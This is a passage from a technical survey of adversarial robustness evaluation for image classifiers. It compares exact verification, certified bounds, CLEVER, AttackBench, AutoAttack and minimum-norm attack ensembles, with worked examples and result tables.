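An Lp norm measures how much pixel values change, which can differ from how noticeable the change is to people. Raising every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes it slightly brighter and has an L2 norm of 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white has almost the same L2 norm, 1.73, but leaves a visible dot. Lp distance may also have little to do with attackers' goals. Carlini and colleagues call Lp threat models highly limited and give the example of malware, where an attacker has to preserve the program's behaviour but does not need to keep the change small.

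They defend Lp distance because it is well defined and supports principled work. They also argue that a model without robustness to small Lp changes will almost certainly not be robust under more realistic conditions. Croce and colleagues likewise call Lp robustness necessary but not sufficient. The argument is convincing for images, because an attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too. It is weaker for malware, because a small change to the classifier's input may not correspond to any working program.

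Maho and colleagues answer the objection about perception. Adversarial perturbations usually have small amplitude and spread over the whole image, like an invisible watermark, and they consider L2 a good indicator of image quality for such changes. They accept that a perceptual measure would be better, but find it more complex and harder to interpret. Their argument does not cover the white dot.

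Researchers have proposed threat models closer to human perception, including small rotations and shifts, changes of colour, and changes to a neural network's internal representation of the image. The minimum-norm approach can work with some of these. ALMA, for example, minimises perceptual distances. The same summary measures then apply, but researchers still have to decide which distances count as small.

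Lp robustness also has uses that don't involve an attacker. The RobustBench website lists transfer learning, where a network trained on one task is adapted to another, and interpretability. Carlini and colleagues add worst-case testing. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attack searches for it directly.

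## Checking attacks against exact and certified distances

Comparing two attacks shows only which found the shorter perturbation. To learn how much an attack overestimates the minimal distance, researchers have to compute that distance exactly, which is possible for some small networks. For larger networks, they can sometimes prove a lower bound on it.

### Solving a small network exactly

The exact methods work on networks built from linear layers and ReLUs, units that output max(z, 0) for an input z. Such a network is linear wherever no ReLU switches between off (z below zero) and on. The ellipse has a curved margin, but a network with a single ReLU can approximate it:

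p(x) = 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 + ReLU(0.4x₁ + 3.2x₂ − 2.68).

The network p is the larger of the tangents to f at (1, 0.5) and (1.2, 0.9). A solver can handle the ReLU's two states as separate problems. With the ReLU off, the nearest point to (1, 0.5) where p reaches zero is (1.767, 0.617), at distance 0.775. With it on, the nearest is (1.112, 0.835), at distance 0.353. The two cases cover every input, so 0.353 is the exact minimum distance for this network. DeepFool stops at (1.2, 0.9), at distance 0.447, which is 27% more than the minimum.

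Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave this case split to a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimizes under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with output y and an input z known to lie between l and u, they add a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

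Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and a = 1 forces y to equal z. The solver then minimizes the distance under the constraint that the label changes. L1 and L∞ distances can be expressed with linear constraints, while L2 requires a solver that accepts a quadratic objective.

Other solvers check whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed radius. Reluplex, which extends methods for checking whether a set of logical and linear constraints can be satisfied, either returns such an example or proves that there is none. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses Reluplex inside a binary search for the minimal distance. On the one-ReLU network, a search starting from DeepFool's 0.447 takes nine Reluplex calls to narrow the minimal distance to an interval shorter than 0.001, the precision used in that paper.

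### Why the cost grows so quickly

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. The network that Carlini and colleagues tested had 72 hidden units, so it has up to about 5 × 10²¹ combinations. Solvers rule out most of them without trying each one, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Solving time depends less on the total number of ReLUs than on how many can change state within the radius. In the one-ReLU example, if no coordinate moves by more than 0.1, the ReLU's input is at most −0.32, so the ReLU stays off and needs no switch. At a radius of 0.2, its input can reach 0.04, and the solver has to consider both states. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs. After training with a provably robust loss, an average of 121 ReLUs per image could change state, and the solver took 3.5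 seconds per image. After adversarial training, 546 could change state, and it took 136 seconds. In the largest network they tested, about 1,900 of the 107,496 ReLUs could change state.

### How close the Carlini–Wagner attack came

Carlini and colleagues chose ten MNIST images and attacked each toward its nine wrong classes, which gave 90 runs for each combination of network and norm. They used versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack for L1 and L∞, then used Reluplex to search for shorter adversarial perturbations. The next table covers only the runs that Reluplex finished. The last column gives the average percentage, over those runs, by which the exact distance improved on the attack's.

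| Network and norm | Finished runs, of 90 | Carlini–Wagner | Exact minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues excluded the ordinary network under L1 because too few runs finished. The other rows may also make the attack look better than it is. On the ordinary network under L∞, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in the finished runs but 0.063 over all 90, so the result leaves out many of the inputs with longer distances. The paper gives no running times.

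Some errors were much larger than the averages. In many runs the exact distance was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's, and an attack that did badly toward one target class often did badly toward the others. In the worst cases, gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example and settled in a local minimum. A small first step toward the exact solution fixed this, but an attacker doesn't know that direction, and random first steps did not help much.

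The errors had little effect on the comparison between the two networks. On the 35 L∞ runs that finished for both, adversarial training multiplied the exact distance by 4.2 and the attack's distance by 4.3. In 7 of those runs, however, the exact distance was shorter after adversarial training, by an average of 12.8%.

### What projected gradient descent missed

Tjeng and colleagues compared projected gradient descent, a fixed-budget attack, with exact verification. For some networks, their solver checked every image in the MNIST test set and either found an adversarial example within the radius or proved that none existed. The next table shows the exact accuracy of four convolutional networks alongside their accuracy under projected gradient descent. Each network was trained with a provably robust loss at the radius shown.

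| L∞ radius | Accuracy under attack | Exact accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% | 5.1 |
| 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% | 5.1 |

At the largest radius, the attack missed adversarial examples for nearly 10% of the test images. It almost always succeeded when an image's minimal distance was small, but much less often when that distance was close to the radius. Gradient descent finds an adversarial example only if it starts at a point from which it can descend to one, and few adversarial examples lie within the radius when the minimal distance is close to it. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could therefore resist the attack merely because its adversarial examples lie just inside the radius, where the attack tends to miss them.

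### Certified lower bounds

A certified lower bound is a radius within which a proof rules out any change of label. It takes less computation than the exact distance because the proof can use a simplified network, as long as that network still allows every output the real one can produce. One common simplification lets the switch a take any value between 0 and 1. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 3, an input of 0 then allows any output from 0 to 0.75, instead of exactly 0. If the simplified network keeps its label throughout the ball, so does the real one. Otherwise, the real network's label may or may not change within the ball.

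Such bounds can be loose. On small undefended MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified L∞ bound was less than half the exact minimum, averaged over 100 images. Their solver was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex under L∞, although they took the Reluplex times from another paper.

A lower bound can also come from the steepness of the margin. If the gradient's dual norm never exceeds L within radius R of the input, the margin needs a distance of at least |f(x)|/L to reach zero, so the minimal distance is at least

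min( |f(x)|/L, R ).

In the running example, f is −2 at the start. Within L2 distance R = 0.3, the gradient's length is at most 6.71, so the lower bound is 2/6.71 = 0.298. DDN's result from seven iterations gives an upper bound of 0.354, and the true distance is 0.350. The lower bound falls to 0.242 with R = 0.5 and to 0.045 with R = 5, because the larger ball contains much steeper parts of the margin.

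On a test set, the attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy at a given radius, and the certificates give a lower bound.

 

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) tries to narrow this interval by improving the verification of each input.

Tjeng and colleagues tightly bounded the adversarial accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks. For a small convolutional network at an L∞ radius of 2/255, the true value lies between 49.8% and 50.2%. Projected gradient descent and the best earlier certificates had bounded it between 46.4% and 51.8%. For a residual network at 8/255, it lies between 22.4% and 22.7%. Both networks were trained with a loss that makes certificates easier to find, which lowered their clean accuracy to 61% and 27%, respectively.

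### CLEVER: estimating a lower bound by sampling

For a large network, finding the largest gradient in a ball exactly is as impractical as finding the minimal distance. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed to estimate it from samples. Their score, CLEVER, uses the same formula as the steepness bound above, with an estimate in place of L:

1. Draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points from the ball of radius R = 5 around the image.
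2. Compute the gradient of the difference between two logits at every point, and keep the largest dual norm in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of L.
4. Divide the difference between the logits at the original image by the estimate, and cap the result at R.

The third step relies on extreme value theory, which shows that if the maxima of large batches have a limiting distribution, it must be one of three types. The procedure computes 512,000 gradients for each target class, about ten times as many as Rony and colleagues counted for a full Carlini–Wagner search on an MNIST image.

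The next table compares average CLEVER scores with the average L2 distances that the Carlini–Wagner attack found on the same images.

| Network | Target class | Carlini–Wagner | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | any | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | any | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | random | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | random | 0.595 | 0.466 |
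| Bounded ReLU, MNIST | random | 1.92 | 2.57 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | most probable wrong class | 0.262 | 0.599 |

Weng and colleagues conclude that the scores agree well with attack results, and in the first four rows they are plausible lower bounds. The scores in the last two rows can't be valid lower bounds, because they exceed distances at which an attack has already succeeded. The same is true of 5 of the paper's 33 targeted L2 averages, including these two. For individual images on Inception-v3, the score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner distance in 15% to 25% of cases, depending on the target, though usually by a small amount. On the other two ImageNet networks, it did so in at most 4% of cases.

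The sampling may be part of the problem. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so almost every sampled CIFAR-10 image is about 5 away from the original. The label often changes within a distance of 0.2, where samples almost never fall.

### The dispute over masked gradients

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER's estimate of a bound need not be a valid bound. His counterexample places a staircase function, which rounds each input value, in front of an undefended network. Every sampled gradient is then zero, so CLEVER scores the network as if it were constant. CLEVER would give the rounded version of the ellipse its maximum score, 5, although raising x₂ by just over 0.35 changes the label.

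CLEVER is only meant for functions with a bounded slope, which rules out a staircase. Goodfellow therefore replaced the staircase's jumps with very narrow ramps. The new function meets the condition, but CLEVER's samples can miss the ramps with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. He added that rounding in a computer can have the same effect by accident, for instance when units saturate. CLEVER doesn't detect these failures, so a user can't tell from a high score whether the network is robust.

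Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. It uses logits to avoid softmax saturation and samples many points, which makes it likely to escape small regions with masked gradients. For steps without a useful derivative, they apply BPDA. They tested this with 100 images on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network. The average score for the most probable wrong class fell from 0.142 without any defence to 0.102 after reducing the colour depth and 0.115 after JPEG compression, so the defences had not inflated it.

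The reply deals with the staircase when the user knows it is there, which Goodfellow had already allowed for, but it does not turn the estimate into a bound. Suppose the starting point in the rounded ellipse example is (1, 0.849), which rounds to (1, 0.8), where the margin is −0.44. With BPDA and R = 0.1, the largest gradient has length 7.53, so even perfect sampling gives a score of 0.058. The true distance is far smaller, because raising x₂ by little more than 0.001 makes it round to 0.9 and changes the label. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) agreed with Goodfellow and described CLEVER as a statistical approximation with a soundness problem.

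The reply also introduced a second-order score, which uses the gradient at the input and the largest curvature in the ball. On the ellipse, whose curvature is the same everywhere, this gives a lower bound of 0.342, close to the true distance of 0.350. On a CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was higher for 82% of images when the target was the most probable wrong class, but for only 24% when the target was random.

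Later methods give answers with a stated probability of being correct. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis*, report lower bounds up to 3.31 times as large as those of related methods, with at least 99% confidence.

### How far exact distances reach today

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, computed near-exact L∞ distances for 12 ordinary, fully connected MNIST networks. They used the first 100 training and first 100 test images, excluding any that a given network misclassified, which left 2,301 network-image pairs. For each pair, they searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, with a limit of one hour per solver query. The search located the distance to within one grid step of 0.002, or half a grey level, for all but 61 pairs.

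For 11 of the 12 networks, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of unusually robust images and so a mean larger than its median. Distances did not differ significantly between training and test images. In a follow-up on MNIST, Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that distances usually differ significantly between classes, so a small sample of images has to cover the classes evenly.

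On the training images, the search took an average of 3.5 hours of processor time per image and network. At that rate, checking one network on all 10,000 MNIST test images would take about four years of processor time. Tjeng and colleagues covered the whole test set in about ten hours because they tested only one radius, on networks that were easy to verify.

L0 requires different methods because the solver has to consider every possible choice of pixels. *FocusBranch* (2026) proved robustness for 99.8% of its candidate cases when an attacker could change three pixels and 86.6% when an attacker could change five, usually with a limit of 30 minutes per case. It tested its one CIFAR-10 network only at three pixels because the bounds were too loose for larger numbers of pixels.

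Bosman and colleagues also tried to compute L∞ distances for CIFAR-10 networks, but exact verification required too much computation to give dependable results. They write that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks. The gap between the distances attacks find and the true minimum therefore remains unknown for the large CIFAR-10 networks that lead RobustBench. The 12% measured on a network with 72 hidden units is a poor estimate of this gap, since the attack's error varied widely even among the images tested on that network.

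## Computational cost against tightness: benchmarks and attack ensembles

For networks too large for exact verification, the best available check on an attack is to compare it with other attacks that use the same amount of computation. Published comparisons rarely keep computation equal. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 follow-up to the AttackBench benchmark, attributes the disagreement among published results to this and two other causes. Papers choose different networks and measures of success, and they use library versions of attacks that nobody has checked against the original code.

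The effect can be large, as with the two versions of DeepFool, whose mean distances on CIFAR-10 differed almost fivefold. Step counts are also hard to compare. FMN makes 2,000 passes through the network in a 1,000-step run, while a Carlini–Wagner search that runs 1,000 steps for each of nine values of c makes 18,000.

### Counting queries

The query, meaning one forward or one backward pass, is a fairer unit. The next table lists how many queries each attack needs per step and how many steps 2,000 queries allow on a ten-class classifier.

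| Attack | Forward | Backward | What 2,000 queries buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1 | up to 10, one per class | far more than it uses |
| Projected gradient descent, APGD | 1 | 1 | 100 steps at each of ten radii |
| Carlini–Wagner, EAD | 1 | 1 | 1,000 steps, shared among all values of c |
| FAB, all classes | 2 | 9 | about 180 steps |
| FAB, one target class | 2 | 1 | about 660 steps |
| Brendel–Bethge | 1 | 1 | up to 1,000 steps, less the search for a start |
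| DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD, σ-zero | 1 | 1 | 1,000 steps |

On the ellipse, where the true distance is 0.350, DeepFool stops at 0.447 after 3 queries. FAB reaches 0.353 after 9, DDN 0.354 after 15 and FMN 0.350 after 21. These counts include the forward pass that checks the last point.

Query counts are only a rough measure of running time. When Cinà and colleagues ran five leading L∞ attacks on one image at a time, all five took between 9 and 12 seconds. In batches, the times ranged from 282 to 712 seconds, mostly because some implementations process batches less efficiently. Query counts don't depend on the implementation's efficiency, but they leave out the work that attacks like Brendel–Bethge do between queries.

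### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original code, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but its counts for the two datasets, 510 and 140, add up to 650.

A wrapper around each network counts the passes. Once an attack has used its 2,000 queries for an image, the wrapper returns the correct class and a zero gradient, so the program keeps running but can't make progress. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example found during the run, because many implementations return the last one instead. The scores therefore reflect the best example each program found, and a user who runs the same code directly may get larger perturbations.

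Fixed-budget attacks get ten runs of 100 steps to search for the smallest radius that works. Under L2, the search starts at radius 1, then doubles the radius after a failure or halves it after a success until it has one radius that works and one that doesn't. It then bisects the interval between them. On the ellipse, a perfect attack would succeed at 1 and 0.5 and fail at 0.25, and the remaining seven runs would narrow the distance to an interval 0.002 wide.

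Since the true distances are unknown, the reference for each image is the shortest perturbation that any implementation found. An attack's optimality score on one network is

(ρ·ε₀ − area under the attack's robustness curve) / (ρ·ε₀ − area under the reference curve).

Here ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest radius at which the reference curve reaches zero, and both areas are measured up to ε₀. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1 (100%), and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. The overall score is the average over a dataset's networks.

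Suppose two attacks, P and Q, find the following distances for five images, the first of which the network already gets wrong:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Q | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Reference | 0 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |

With ρ = 0.8 and ε₀ = 0.9, ρ·ε₀ is 0.72, so P scores (0.72 − 0.38)/(0.72 − 0.35) = 0.92. Each attack scores below 1 on its own, and the two combined score 1.

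The score is sensitive to the most robust image. If the fifth distance were 3 for both attacks, P's score would rise to 0.98 and Q's to 0.96, although their errors on the other images would not change. A gap of one or two points can therefore occur even when perturbations are much too long on some images. Failing on the fifth image would not lower an attack's score, because the curves end at that image's distance.

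### Which attacks won

The table lists the three best attacks for each norm, with their scores in percent. VFGA is a fast L0 attack that stops early, and BIM is the iterative gradient sign method or its L2 version.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2 |
| L1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9, FMN 90.4 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, targeted APGD 94.8 |
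| L2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9, targeted APGD 92.2 | DDN 98.6, targeted APGD 98.1, BIM 97.3 |
| L∞ | targeted APGD 97.6, APGD 97.5, BIM 94.6 | targeted APGD 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2 |

APGD was designed for a fixed radius, but it ranks among the best minimum-norm attacks when combined with a search over radii. Cinà and colleagues point out that nearly all the top attacks normalize or project the gradient, so step length does not depend on the gradient's size, and that none of the winners uses a fixed step size. The winners under L0 and L2, σ-zero and DDN, were developed by people who also built the benchmark. Using default settings for every attack limits the room for bias, but several of these attacks were tuned for the same budget of 1,000 steps.

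*Evaluating the Evaluators* adds no new experiments and names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently did best. That holds only under norms that suit each attack, since σ-zero handles only L0, DDN handles only L2, and PDPGD scored just 39.3 under L0 on CIFAR-10.

The benchmark reports scores only for library versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, not for the original code. The best version's L2 scores on CIFAR-10 average 81.8 across networks, near the middle of the 15 attacks tested under that norm. On the undefended network it was much closer to the top, scoring 96.0 against 98.9 for the best attack. The benchmark limited the whole search for c to 2,000 queries, a small fraction of what the attack normally uses, so the scores are weak evidence of its accuracy with a full search.

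The L∞ version did much worse, scoring 62.5, just below the one-step fast gradient sign method at 62.9. One likely reason is that its threshold falls slowly. Reaching a distance of 0.004 takes more than 50 successive minimizations, so 2,000 queries leave fewer than 40 for each.

DeepFool's original code averaged 40.7 under L2, almost the same as Foolbox's version and third from last among the 15 attacks. It used only 28 queries on average on the undefended network. Allowing more queries would not help, because the attack stops as soon as the label changes.

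### One attack, several results

The library used to run an attack can matter as much as the choice of attack. The next table gives the L2 scores of five versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack on two CIFAR-10 networks. Jérôme Rony, one of the benchmark's developers, maintains the AdvLib library.

| Library | Undefended network | Network trained to be less confident on adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
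| AdvLib | 96.0 | 81.3 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 77.0 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 95.2 |
| ART | 84.8 | 88.6 |
| TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 44.8 |

Cinà and colleagues traced some of the gaps to particular lines of code. Under L1, APGD scored 90.9 on CIFAR-10 with its original code and 25.6 in ART, which restarts the attack five times at each radius instead of once. The restarts used up the queries before the search reached small radii. On ImageNet under L2, the original APGD scored 36.2 and AdvLib's version 95.9. The original used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib defaults to the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Other implementations crashed, including TorchAttacks' DeepFool on certain labels and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN during projection.

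Averages over networks can also hide a single large failure. One of the five CIFAR-10 networks keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its gradients unreliable. Under L∞, AdvLib's version of FAB scored 0.6 on this network and between 96.6 and 98.4 on the other four. Its average on those four was 97.8, close to the best average of 98.6, from the original APGD. Its failure on one network explains FAB's absence from the top five better than its inefficient code does. ALMA also did poorly on this network under L2, scoring 37.6 compared with 98.9 on the undefended network.

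The appendix may give far too high a score to some implementations that mostly failed, so its lowest scores need caution. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass, so it "succeeded" only on the 5.2% of images that the network already misclassified. By the formula it should score 0, but the appendix gives it 66.2 under L2, almost the same as DeepFool's 67.2 on that network.

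### AutoAttack

Most evaluations of defenses use AutoAttack, which combines four attacks at one radius. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it because many new defenses had reported robustness that disappeared under a better attack. The components are:

| Component | How it searches | Queries per image |
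|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps, any wrong class | 200 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 100 steps toward each of the nine likeliest wrong classes | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 100 steps toward each of the same nine classes | about 2,700 |
| Square Attack | random changes to square patches, without gradients | up to 5,000 |

An image that survives all four of AutoAttack's attacks takes about 9,700 queries. FAB is the only minimum-norm attack among them, and AutoAttack checks only whether the distance FAB finds is below the perturbation radius.

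APGD's step size starts at twice the radius, and the first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. The user has to choose only the number of steps. APGD reduced accuracy further than the best of six versions of projected gradient descent on 32 of 43 networks with the cross-entropy loss, and on 35 with the DLR loss.

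The targeted DLR loss divides the difference between the correct class's logit and the target's by the difference between the largest logit and the average of the third and fourth largest. If the denominator used only the third-largest logit instead of that average, as in the untargeted loss, the ratio would always be 1 when the target was the third most likely class.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defenses, not counting those that use randomness. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the one reported by its developers, who had tested it using projected gradient descent with 180 restarts.

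These results show the value of combining different kinds of attack. On a network that keeps only its largest activations, the same defense that defeated FAB in AttackBench, the four components left accuracies of 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4%, in the order of the table above. The network's clean accuracy was also 79.3%, so FAB found no adversarial examples. When an image counted as broken if any component succeeded, accuracy fell to 18.5%, compared with the 52.4% that the defense's developers had reported. Across all 49 networks, targeted APGD left accuracy at most 12 percentage points higher than the best single component did. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

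Minimum-norm attacks are a poor fit for classifiers that make random choices at test time. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their main tests of such defenses because its adversarial examples lie on or very near the decision boundary, where a small random change can restore the correct label.

AutoAttack became the standard because two groups that run it on the same network at the same radius get nearly the same result without tuning. RobustBench adopted it for its leaderboard, which covered more than 120 defenses by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein offered it as a minimal test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

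### Ensembles built for a query budget

AutoAttack doesn't show how close its result is to the best that other attacks could find, and its users can't trade accuracy for computation. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* replaced manual selection of the component attacks with automatic selection, but still at a single radius. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used minimum-norm attacks to extend the idea to whole robustness curves.

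The pool contains σ-zero, FMN, DDN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD and APGDmin. Besides an ordinary run, each attack has nine targeted runs, and all but DDN and ALMA have five random restarts. A run lasts 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, and the distance found so far is saved every 10 queries. These records show what any combination of shortened runs would have achieved, without running the attacks again.

A greedy algorithm then divides the budget:

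1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. For each run, consider raising its allocation to a higher multiple of 100 queries.
3. Compute how much each change would raise the average optimality score over 17 training networks, and divide the gain by the number of added queries.
4. Make the change with the largest gain per query, and repeat until the budget runs out or nothing improves the score.

In the example with attacks P and Q, suppose P takes 1,000 queries and Q takes 500. Q alone raises the score by 0.168 per 100 queries and P by only 0.092, so the algorithm chooses Q first, even though P is the stronger attack. Adding P then raises the score from 0.84 to 1, a gain of 0.016 per 100 queries. The procedure doesn't guarantee the best allocation, but finding it exactly would require checking far too many combinations.

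The algorithm never takes queries away from a run, so the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries are nested, and a user can extend a smaller one without starting again. The largest ones divide their queries as follows:

| Norm | Allocation of 12,000 queries |
|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 8,500, PDPGD 3,200, FMN 300 |
| L1 | APGDmin 9,000, PDPGD 2,700, FMN 300 |
| L2 | PDGD 6,100, ALMA 3,000, APGDmin 2,900 |
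| L∞ | APGDmin 7,500, PDPGD 3,500, FMN 1,000 |

DDN, the best L2 attack in AttackBench, receives no queries in the ensemble at any budget. The best single attack can add nothing to an ensemble if the other members together find equally short perturbations on the same images. PDPGD did badly under L0 in AttackBench, but it was selected for the L0 ensemble after Scionis and colleagues replaced its L0 proximal operator with one that gives sparser perturbations.

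### The ensembles against AutoAttack

The test used 13 networks not used to build the ensembles, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The next table shows the average optimality scores, then the number of networks on which the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, over the whole curve and at the standard radius.

| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Whole curve | Standard radius |
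|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The comparison over whole curves somewhat favors the ensembles. Scionis and colleagues drew straight lines between AutoAttack's results at ten radii, but robustness curves usually lie below such lines, so AutoAttack's true scores are probably a little higher. The reference also comes from the same pool as the ensembles and includes none of AutoAttack's results.

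The comparison at the standard radius has neither problem, and the ensemble still does better there under L2. It left accuracy 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack did on average, and on one ImageNet network it left 15.5% against AutoAttack's 20.3%. Under L1 the ensemble's average advantage was 0.6 points, while under L∞ AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points. Scionis and colleagues note that their ensembles were built to fit whole curves, which puts them at a disadvantage at any single radius.

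Whether AutoAttack or the minimum-norm ensemble needs fewer queries depends on the network. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once one of its component attacks succeeds, so its average at one radius ranged from 192 queries per image on a network with no robustness to 7,006 on a very robust one. The minimum-norm ensemble always uses its full budget but gives robust accuracy at every radius. On a robust network, running AutoAttack at two radii takes more queries than the largest minimum-norm ensemble.

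A score of 99.6 means that an ensemble nearly matches the best results from its own pool of attacks. If every attack in the pool misses the nearest adversarial example for an image, the reference misses it too. Since the pool holds only gradient attacks, masked gradients can make every attack in it fail. The pool has no equivalent of Square Attack, which AutoAttack includes for such cases. Building the reference under L2 takes roughly 95,000 queries per image on each reference network, though users of the finished ensembles don't have to repeat these runs.

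Nested budgets can still save work when someone compares a new defense with an established one, because more queries can only lower a measured curve. If the new defense's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below the old one's after 12,000, the remaining 8,000 can't reverse the result. This doesn't prove that the new defense is weaker, because a better attack might lower the old one's curve further.

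### Choosing an attack

The best choice depends on the norm and on how many queries are available per image.

| Norm | A few hundred queries | About 2,000 | 4,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | VFGA, on small images | σ-zero | σ-zero with restarts, plus PDPGD |
| L1 | Foolbox's EAD | PDPGD or APGD | APGDmin with restarts, plus PDPGD |
| L2 | SuperDeepFool or a short DDN run | DDN | PDGD, ALMA and APGDmin |
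| L∞ | trust-region attack | targeted APGD | APGDmin and FMN, then PDPGD |

Attacks that need little computation vary in quality. VFGA changed the label of only 63.6% of ImageNet images. Foolbox's EAD scored 90.7 on ImageNet with about 600 queries, but 70 on CIFAR-10. The trust-region attack, published in 2018, limits each step to the area where a simple approximation of the network still holds. AdvLib's version averaged 81.4 under L∞ on the five CIFAR-10 networks with about 130 queries per image, far above DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. The evidence for SuperDeepFool still comes only from its developers.

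For a claim about one stated L∞ radius, AutoAttack remains the better choice because it is slightly stronger there and its results can be compared with the RobustBench leaderboard. For L2 distances or a whole curve, the ensembles are tighter. If a defense might mask its gradients, the evaluator should add Square Attack at a few radii, or an attack adapted to the defense, even when compute is limited.

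## Minimum-norm attacks in adversarial training and margin maximization

Adversarial training updates a classifier on inputs that an attack perturbs during training. The standard version, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, uses one radius ε for the whole dataset. At each step, projected gradient descent searches the ball of radius ε around every training input for the perturbation with the highest loss, and training then updates the network's parameters to lower the loss there. With a minimum-norm attack, training can instead use the nearest adversarial example to each input, at any distance.

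Two starting points in the running example show the difference when ε = 0.5 under L2. Within that distance of (1, 0.5), the highest logit margin is 1.14, at (1.140, 0.980), well outside the ellipse. For (0, 0.1), whose nearest boundary point is 0.9 away, the highest margin is −2.56, at (0, 0.6), which the classifier still labels correctly. Training on nearest adversarial examples would use (1.111, 0.832) and (0, 1), both on the boundary.

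### Fine-tuning on DeepFool's perturbations

In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained each of their four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs (passes through the training set) at half the usual learning rate. One run used only images perturbed by DeepFool, another used only images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, and a third used the original images. They then measured the mean relative distance with DeepFool.

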